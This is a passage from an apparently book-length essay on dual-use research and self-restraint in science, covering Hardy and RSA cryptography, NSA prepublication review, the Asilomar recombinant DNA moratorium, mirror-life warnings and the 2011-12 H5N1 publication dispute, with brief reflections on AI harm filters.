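Hardy's main evidence was that nobody had yet found a use in war for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years. He also thought the useful parts of mathematics were generally the dull parts, because an engineer needs little beyond elementary technique. Neither point rules out a military use. Alan Cain observes in a note to *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019) that Hardy saw no necessary connection between beauty and uselessness. On this reading,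 Hardy misjudged only how likely the applications were and how soon they would come.

The edition also reprints a January 1940 magazine article that Hardy reused in the essay. In the article, he conceded that gunnery experts and aircraft designers needed mathematical training, and that real mathematics provided the best. Mathematicians were therefore indirectly responsible for the mathematics of war, even if their theorems had no part in it.

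Hardy cared about consequences. *Hardy's deep sigh* (Skovsmose, 2024) describes how he shared the anti-war views of his friend Bertrand Russell, whom Trinity College dismissed in 1916 for his writings against the First World War. Hardy was secretary of the Cambridge branch of the Union of Democratic Control, which was sceptical of the war. He wrote that no mathematician would regret it if number theory could relieve human suffering. But he thought science was doing at least as much harm as good in wartime, and he was glad that number theory was too remote from ordinary life to contribute to the harm.

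Skovsmose calls this a thesis of innocence and contrasts it with a "doctrine of neutrality", the assumption that people can do any kind of mathematics without considering its effects on society. Hardy, by contrast, thought science in general could do great harm, and he exempted one part of it because that part was useless. Evidence could therefore prove him wrong, and Skovsmose thinks modern cryptography has done so. The doctrine of neutrality is harder to refute because people seldom state it. In Skovsmose's account, university courses in algebra or calculus leave the ethical questions out.

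Skovsmose also cites relativity and the atomic bomb, which is a weaker counterexample. Einstein's equation relates mass to energy, but Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission through chemistry, and physicists had to measure the neutrons that fission released. Skovsmose's claim that number theory can be harmful in just the same way as ballistics also goes too far. A ballistic table helps a gunner hit a target, whereas encryption conceals a message, which may be an order to attack or a patient's medical record.

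### Why factoring is a matter of security

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. An embassy could manage this by sending a courier, but a bank with a million customers could not. Public-key encryption removes the need for a shared secret. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt those messages.

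The best-known system is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1977. The computer scientist Susan Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, describes the general method. With very small numbers it works like this:

1. The receiver chooses two primes, p = 61 and q = 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233.
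2. The receiver also calculates (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120 and keeps this number secret.
3. The receiver chooses a public exponent that has no factor in common with 3120, here 17, and publishes 3233 and 17.
4. The private exponent is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. Here it is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.

A sender turns letters into numbers, with A as 01, B as 02 and so on, so "HI" becomes 0809, or 809. The sender then raises 809 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, which mathematicians write as

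809¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1171

The receiver recovers the message with the private exponent:

1171²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 809

This works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. In this example, it implies that when a number is raised to the power 46,801 (17 × 2753) and the result is divided by 3233, the remainder is the original number.

An eavesdropper can see 3233, 17 and 1171. Anyone who factors 3233 into 61 and 53 can calculate 3120, repeat the fourth step to obtain 2753, and then read every message to that receiver. Factoring a number this small is easy, because dividing by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes in order finds 53 on the sixteenth attempt. The primes in Landau's 1988 description have about 50 digits, so the same procedure could take around 10⁴⁸ divisions.

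Faster methods of factoring exist, and the safety of a key depends on how good they become. Skovsmose cites a textbook by Manfred Schroeder that estimates it would take 40 trillion years to factor a large product of two primes. The 1983 edition gave this estimate for a number with 100 digits, but by the third edition, in 1997, the same estimate required 200 digits. Nobody had proved that factoring must be slow. Landau notes that nobody had proved RSA secure either, although Michael Rabin showed that a variation of it is secure if factoring is infeasible.

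A mathematician who discovered a fast method of factoring would have answered an old question about whole numbers and also made it possible to read other people's messages, including any that an eavesdropper had recorded years before. The proof need not mention codes. This difficulty returned in 2026, when AI systems found weaknesses in encryption.

### The same discovery in secret and in public

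Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. A group at MIT followed with RSA a year later, and *Scientific American* described it in August 1977. The group offered its technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). The full paper came out in a journal in 1978.

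Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, had already made the same discoveries. James Ellis argued around 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory, found a method essentially the same as RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon found one like Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

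*Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, from CSL, a University of Illinois laboratory, dates the British work to the 1960s, but only Ellis's first thoughts could be that early. It also reports a claim by Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), that the agency had the idea a decade before Diffie and Hellman. Inman offered no evidence.

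Secrecy kept Cocks's method from other governments for about four years, until RSA appeared. For another twenty years, secrecy hid little more than who had been first. GCHQ had none of the problems that defeated Szilard in 1939. Everyone who knew the secret worked for one employer, GCHQ needed no rival laboratory's agreement, and there were no public papers on the subject that could alert foreign scientists by suddenly ceasing to appear. The secret did not leak, but people elsewhere worked out the method for themselves, which GCHQ could not have prevented.

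### The letter and the secrecy orders

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had little competition from universities. According to its internal history, quoted in Stanford Magazine, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although the two men had found it without seeing any classified material.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on related research. He warned that publishing papers on encryption might break the laws on exporting weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) adds that a Senate committee concluded he had acted on his own initiative.

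Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal. As Hellman remembered it, the lawyer told him that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. At the symposium that October, Hellman presented the papers of two of his students while they stood beside him on stage, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action. On legal advice, the MIT researchers had stopped distributing their paper, but they resumed after the NSA disowned Meyer's letter, according to a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 1994).

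Hellman had tried to avoid this conflict by asking NSA staff which topics he should leave alone, but they would not tell him. They may have had a good reason, since a list of sensitive topics could show a foreign government where to look. But without such a list, even a researcher who wanted to cooperate could not know what to avoid.

In the spring of 1978 the government used its legal powers. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret from everyone except federal agents, or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both cases drew protests and press coverage, and the government lifted Davida's order in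 June and the other in October. According to Landau, the official explanation in Davida's case was a "bureaucratic snafu".

### Voluntary review

Inman had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. An internal panel gave him a choice between doing nothing, asking Congress for new powers, and seeking voluntary cooperation. He tried Congress first, with a bill modelled on the law that controlled atomic secrets, but the NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". Hellman thought such a law would have failed anyway, because researchers barred from publishing would have given a hundred talks before submitting a paper.

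At Inman's urging, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal, and would return them promptly, explaining any proposed changes as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result.

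Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought spying on poorly protected companies endangered the country more than anything in the papers.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under these procedures and judged that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Over the longer period that ACM examined, the agency suggested "minor" changes to some papers, and some authors agreed not to publish. Such requests were rare, and ACM found no lasting discouragement of research.

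Good relations are weak evidence that the reviews made anyone safer. The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster", its term for a paper with a radical breakthrough, might slip through. The papers by Diffie and Hellman and by the MIT group fitted that description, and they had come out years before the trial began. Authors also sent manuscripts to journals and the NSA at the same time, so colleagues could read a dangerous result while the agency was still considering it. Breit's wartime committee, by contrast, could rely on editors to hold a physics paper back.

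Reviewers who knew the subject did better than officials who did not. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an identification method by Shamir and two other Israeli scientists. The scientists had already presented it at conferences and universities in three parts of the world. Landau concludes that the NSA probably helped get the order lifted, and that the Army's evaluators had not known the work was public.

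### Why the arrangement faded

Inman recalled that the reviews went on for a decade and then "fell apart" because of the "explosion" of uses for cryptography. But in 1994 ACM described the scheme as still running, and so did the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* in 1996. Perhaps nobody ever formally ended it, and it came to matter less. In 1982 the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, few enough for the NSA to read them all. That became much harder as banks, software companies and foreign universities took up the subject.

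Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the government could not stop people from publishing encryption methods but could limit the products that used them. The law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling a stronger version at home was expensive, so many customers in the United States also got weak encryption. Under a 1992 agreement, companies could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month.

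The government largely gave up these controls in January 2000. By then the internet had made strong encryption a commercial necessity, and programmers abroad could add it to freely shared software. So for more than twenty years after RSA became public, the main check was on acquiring the means to use it rather than on publishing it. This check protected the NSA's ability to eavesdrop, but it also left ordinary users easier to rob and spy on.

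Inman later said that foreigners had adopted encryption more slowly than he feared, so it did less damage to intelligence. After thieves copied parts of the F-35 fighter's designs, he said that if he could choose again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect companies. Hellman had won the argument but disliked how he had reached his decision. He remembered thinking, "Forget about what's right", because the controversy gave him such influence. He saw a resemblance to his own reasoning in a film about the Manhattan Project scientists, who had found reasons to continue after Germany's defeat. He still thought he would have done most of the same things, but he knew that his subject might have been something as bad as nuclear weapons.

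### Judging a result by how abstract it is

Few people understood number theory better than Hardy, and he had no wish to mislead. Thirty-three years after his essay, Cocks had a use for it that GCHQ thought worth keeping secret. Hardy's forecast covered only "many years", and thirty-three years could fairly count as that. But a forecast limited in time could not support his conclusion that the real mathematician's conscience was clear for good.

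Hardy could also judge only from what was public. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used the theory of permutations, a part of modern algebra, to work out the wiring of Germany's Enigma cipher machine, but Hardy's essay listed modern algebra among the subjects with no practical use. By the time he finished the essay, mathematicians from his university were secretly breaking Enigma messages at Bletchley Park.

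To foresee RSA in 1940, Hardy would have had to foresee the computer industry. Understanding the theorems better would not have helped him, because the MIT group used Euler's theorem unchanged, 214 years after it was published. By then, computers had made it practical to raise enormous numbers to enormous powers, and had given banks and governments far more to encrypt. Hardy was therefore not negligent by Douglas's standard of what a reasonable person could have anticipated.

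Wishful thinking was only part of the problem. NSA staff had every reason to look for threats, yet they reviewed and approved the application for the government grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. The threat was by then at most a few years away, but according to the agency's history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

Abstractness is still fairly good evidence that a single result is harmless. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each theorem has a one in a thousand chance of acquiring a military use within forty years, independently of the others. Anyone who calls a particular theorem harmless will be right 99.9% of the time. The chance that none of a thousand theorems acquires such a use is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and for ten thousand theorems it is less than 1 in 20,000. A mathematician who proves a few hundred in a lifetime may well never prove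 one that acquires a military use. If an indifferent solver proved ten thousand, its developers could exempt pure mathematics from their filter and be right about nearly every answer, but they would almost certainly release something with a military use.

Blocking all ten thousand would be a poor solution because it would withhold about 9,990 harmless theorems, along with any that, like those behind RSA, both protect and endanger people. Reviewers have much more evidence to judge once somebody turns a theorem into a working method. In 1977 Meyer and Hellman both understood that the new papers would give anyone strong encryption, but they disagreed about whether that was a threat or a protection. Human researchers developed RSA more than two centuries after Euler's theorem, whereas a solver could supply a theorem and a method based on it in the same answer.

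## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: biologists who stopped before the result

The theorems behind RSA could do no harm until somebody built a working system on them. In the early 1970s some biologists began to fear that an experiment could do harm while it was still under way, because an organism used in it might infect people in the laboratory and then spread to everyone else. Keeping the results secret would not have prevented that, so they stopped the experiments.

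### Joining DNA from different organisms

DNA carries an organism's genes. By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism's DNA, join it to DNA from another, and put the combination, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium. The bacterium copied the foreign gene each time it divided, so researchers could make as many copies as they needed. The method also promised useful products. Engineered microbes now make insulin, as Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

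Biologists did much of this work with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. They feared that an altered bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and pass its new genes to other bacteria. A harmless microbe might then resist antibiotics, produce a poison or carry genes from a tumour virus. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), biologists generally believed that this strain could no longer live outside the laboratory. But nobody knew whether that would still be true once it carried foreign genes.

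### The experiment that Berg postponed

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry new genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to test whether *E. coli* would copy the virus's genes, and described the idea in June 1971 at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object to putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people.

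Berg asked other scientists what they thought. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg postponed that part of the work in the autumn. Mertz had doubts too. Distillations magazine quotes her as saying she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

The researchers' training partly explains why an outsider had to raise the alarm. Peterson quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most of the first recombinant DNA researchers came from biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infection. Fredrickson describes laboratories where people sucked up cultures through a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

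There was already some evidence that SV40 was harmless to people. The virus had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and the available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. Scientists discussed this evidence at a meeting in January 1973, but a firmer conclusion required a fuller study.

### From one laboratory to a moratorium

Berg had stopped only his own experiment. In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee, and the Academy put Berg in charge of it.

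According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that others were planning the kind of experiment he had given up. When his committee met in April 1974, Zinder reportedly said that if its members had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into forms that bacteria could copy. The moratorium was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. The paper also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

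The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done. Boyer and Cohen both signed, although they led the field and had more to lose from a delay than most of their colleagues.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

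James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the letter, now called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. He also argued for weakening the bacteria so that they could not survive if they escaped.

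On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and Berg put it to a vote the next day as the lunch bell rang. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

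### Matching containment to the estimated risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most of the work should resume. Their main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they defined four levels:

| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions, added to those above |
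|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no sucking up liquids by mouth |
| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened bacteria |
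| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

They still wanted researchers to defer some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They called the ratings provisional because nobody knew how likely the dangers were.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the day after the conference as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines gave each type of experiment one rating for the laboratory, from P1 to P4, and another for the bacteria, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

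The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. Suppose somebody spills that much and the laboratory's precautions, to invent a figure, keep in all but one bacterium in a thousand. The expected number that escape and survive is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01

The number would be a million if the bacteria were ordinary and all survived. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, which would be wrong if, for example, an untrained worker used the wrong strain and left a door open.

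### What gave the rules force

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Researchers were also used to taking guidance from its committees. In 1975, so few people could do the work that Berg could gather many of the leading researchers in one room.

The biologists also had two advantages over the physicists of 1939. Joliot-Curie could gain credit by publishing while others kept quiet, but a biologist who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing a paper that revealed the breach. The request to pause came publicly from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, whereas Joliot-Curie thought he was dealing with two refugees.

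These pressures had little effect on anyone who needed neither grants nor publications. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research and could not bind a secret military laboratory in another country. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Some local politicians wanted to go much further than the NIH. On the day the NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, debated a total ban on the research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

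### Did the moratorium work?

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine agrees. Berg and Singer were hardly neutral, and no inspectors checked whether scientists kept to the voluntary halt. But there is some direct evidence of compliance from Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who told hundreds of colleagues that he was stopping experiments he had already begun.

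Scientists did not always keep such promises. A few years earlier Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had worried about the hazards of some hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted. The NIH began asking recipients to sign an agreement about precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it.

The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. Researchers had done millions of them without any documented hazard to public health.

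The lack of outbreaks is weak evidence that the moratorium prevented any. There would have been none if the experiments were dangerous and the precautions worked, but also none if the experiments were harmless, with or without the moratorium.

The record after 1978 is better evidence about the experiments themselves, because researchers did many of them with fewer precautions. If a million similar experiments cause no outbreak, we can be about 95% confident that the risk from each is below three in a million. That is reassuring about ordinary experiments, but it is weak evidence about the most dangerous kinds, which relatively few people have done.

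Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that we should judge Asilomar by what people knew in 1975 and ignore the later safety record. On that view, a pause is worthwhile if

p × q × H > c

Here p is the chance that the experiments are dangerous, q is the chance that a pause reveals this in time, H is the harm, and c is the loss from waiting. If p is one in a thousand, q is a half, and H is the million deaths that Mertz imagined, the pause saves 500 lives on average. If p is one in a million, the pause saves half a life on average, and delaying future medicines by seven months could easily do more harm than that.

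So the case for the moratorium depended heavily on a number that nobody knew. Watson heckled at Asilomar that they could not even measure the risks. He thought this was a reason to get on with the work, while Berg thought it was a reason to wait. Waiting seems more reasonable for seven months than for many years. In a 1977 television interview that Distillations quotes, Berg said that the decision had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

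### Weapons and the public

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they feared alarmist reactions and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the subject. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Safety measures such as airlocks and weakened bacteria offer no protection against a government that intends to release a dangerous microbe.

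Critics have also said that the meeting neglected the ethical and legal implications of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer reply that they kept the agenda narrow deliberately, because time was short and the applications were still speculative. This is a poor defence for leaving out weapons, since governments had been developing biological weapons for decades. Peterson more plausibly attributes the omission to fading fear of such weapons in the early 1970s, as the two superpowers moved towards a ban.

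There was also a practical reason to keep the agenda narrow. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) includes an account by one of the few non-scientists at the meeting, who brought many of its leaders back together 25 years later. They agreed that the meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the questions. The molecular biologists there could work out how to contain a bacterium, but they had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping a treaty.

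Other critics objected that scientists had kept the decision to themselves. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium. Some molecular biologists signed the letter, but the conference never formally discussed it. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this model of self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually produces distrust.

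Berg and Singer reply that the scientists' openness encouraged a responsible public debate, helped avoid restrictive national laws and allowed the rules to change as knowledge grew. Cobb gives a less flattering account, in which participants accepted rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones. He also reports that, a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If this had come out, the scientists' rules might have looked like a way to protect their profits.

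### Mirror life

Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked their colleagues not to create mirror life, this time long before anyone could. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones for its proteins. In mirror life, which does not exist, all such molecules would be reversed.

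In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of species. They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, and nobody can test it directly without creating mirror bacteria.

Most of the 38 authors had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. Some had hoped to create them, and Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, by two of the authors, reports that some had spent years working towards the technology. Unlike the virologists who paused their bird flu research in 2012, they gave up the goal before they had a result.

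They asked for much more than Berg's committee had. They want nobody to create mirror organisms, and funders not to support attempts, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also rejected the solution reached at Asilomar, because once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, somebody could remove its weaknesses.

A stricter halt is easier to justify for mirror bacteria because it would sacrifice less. Recombinant DNA transformed biology and medicine, so each month of delay postponed those benefits. Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria that scientists could not get in other ways, and they would not restrict research on most individual mirror molecules because these may be useful as drugs. In the formula above, c is small and H is enormous, so even a very low p could justify stopping.

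### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, 300 people met at Asilomar for the anniversary of the first conference. Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, was among them (Michigan Public, 2025). This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda. They also invited social scientists, activists and researchers from China, which had sent nobody in 1975.

The participants discussed whether to ban mirror life, who should decide and how anyone could enforce the decision. They did not vote on a common set of rules. Cobb reports that they published 27 statements called "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of them. Some of these statements rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* reports that the group that published the 2024 warning also planned further meetings in Britain and Singapore to examine its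 findings.

There is wide agreement that mirror organisms should not be created. John Glass, a co-author, called creating them "a very, very bad idea" and said that pretty much everyone agreed. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult and that scientists still have to decide where restrictions should begin. Adamala and colleagues want to restrict some of the steps that come before a living organism. A chemist who makes mirror molecules for medicine may think that restrictions this early would stop useful work, but much later ones might leave too little time to intervene.

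In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists who were still pushing to ban or heavily restrict mirror life. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect it. Detection could help people respond to an escape, but by then somebody would already have made the organism.

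Enforcement may be harder than in the 1970s. According to the South Seattle Emerald, probably no one could repeat the first Asilomar conference, because so many biologists now have money at stake and no longer discuss their work openly. But mirror bacteria are at least ten years away, and no company depends on selling them. Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and by that standard the warning came early enough.

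### Who would ask the solver?

Berg had not asked Pollack to assess his experiment, and the organisers of the 1973 conference had not planned a discussion of hazards. In both cases somebody heard about interesting research and asked what would happen if it went wrong.

If Mertz had asked an indifferent solver in 1971 whether *E. coli* would copy the genes of SV40, it would have answered only that question. If she had also asked whether the experiment might give somebody cancer, its estimate could have been better than her colleagues'. It would have drawn on microbiology as well as biochemistry, it could have used the polio vaccine records, and it would have had no career to protect.

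But somebody still had to ask, and Pollack could do so only because Mertz talked about her plans at a workshop. A company that puts its questions to a solver in private may have nobody like Pollack listening, and its staff may share the gaps in training that Zinder described.

Developers could automate the question, as LawZero proposes to do with a scaffold that checks each of Scientist AI's answers for harm. Such a check might well have flagged Mertz's experiment if its designers had counted accidental infections as harm. It would be less reliable for mirror life, because a check on single answers can miss a risk that builds up over many of them. "Confronting risks of mirror life," the 2024 warning, identified the danger by considering where a whole line of research was heading.

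A forecast also would not have settled whether to do the experiments. In 1974 an honest solver would have been uncertain, because there were few data and people feared the experiments that could supply them. Berg later wrote that he had deferred his own work until he could be sure there was no risk at all. Hardly any research could meet that standard, and Watson would have accepted much more risk.

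Berg's request was persuasive partly because he had already given up an experiment he wanted to do, and because Boyer and Cohen signed it even though it would delay their own work. An indifferent solver loses nothing by stopping, so its stopping would not show other researchers that anyone took the danger seriously. Its developers could show that by giving up a profitable line of research before asking their competitors to do the same.

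## Bird flu experiments and the dispute over publishing them

In January 2001, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reported that they had accidentally made mousepox far more lethal to mice. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. The researchers had altered the virus to make infected mice infertile, hoping to control the mice that periodically overrun Australian farms. Vaccination also protected mice against the altered virus less well than it should have.

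According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, a CSIRO committee and an Australian government committee reviewed the proposal in advance. The researchers pointed out that a lethal virus was possible but thought it unlikely. They misjudged the odds, but they were probably not negligent by Douglas's standard, since they had thought about the risk and asked other people to check their reasoning.

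The team then had to decide whether to publish. Publishing might help somebody make smallpox more lethal in a similar way. But another laboratory could stumble on the same result, and governments could not prepare for a danger they did not know about. The team published in the *Journal of Virology*. East Bay Express' *Publish and Perish?* describes a press release in which the scientists warned about biological warfare, called for stronger treaties and defended their decision. One of them, Ronald Jackson, recalled that some journalists thought the experiment should never have happened, while others praised the team's openness. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the security worries completely overshadowed the work's original purpose.

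In 2004 the American government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on such research. The board faced its hardest case in 2011.

### Two teams with the same question

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it from birds, and nobody knew whether the virus could change enough to spread through the air between people.

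Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, tried to find out whether the bird flu virus could adapt to mammals. If it could, governments would have more reason to watch infected poultry closely and stockpile vaccines. The groups used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do, and each produced a virus that spread between them through the air.

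Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*, and the board reviewed both that autumn. In December it advised the authors and journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* explains that the board feared somebody might create such a virus and release it deliberately. Butler and Ledford (2012), in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*, report a second fear, that full publication would lead more laboratories to work on these viruses and make an accident more likely.

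Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, a timeline of the dispute, records that flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012. They planned to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days but did not resume for about a year. Berg's moratorium began before anyone had done the experiments he feared most, whereas the flu researchers had already made their viruses when they paused.

### Why the board changed its advice

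Leaving out the details would have worked only if health officials could still get them. The countries where H5N1 was circulating had the most use for the information, and some had supplied the virus samples that made flu research possible. But no system existed for sending sensitive results only to the people who needed them, and creating one raised difficult legal questions. According to MDedge, a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) supported full publication in February.

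The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the meeting from the perspective of one board member, the virologist Michael Imperiale. With the compromise gone, the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, were among those who argued for publication.

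The authors had revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board had heard a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some revision.

The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would let a reader do. The majority thought the virus it described was not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the paper. The minority thought it was both, and that the danger was immediate. All 18 voting members had the same manuscript and could question its author. If they could not agree on this, a rule for blocking "dangerous" papers will not produce consistent decisions, whether the reviewers are people or software.

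Imperiale found the public health argument compelling but was exhausted afterwards. He remembered sitting in an empty part of the airport and thinking, "what if something bad does happen?"

### A manuscript that needed an export licence

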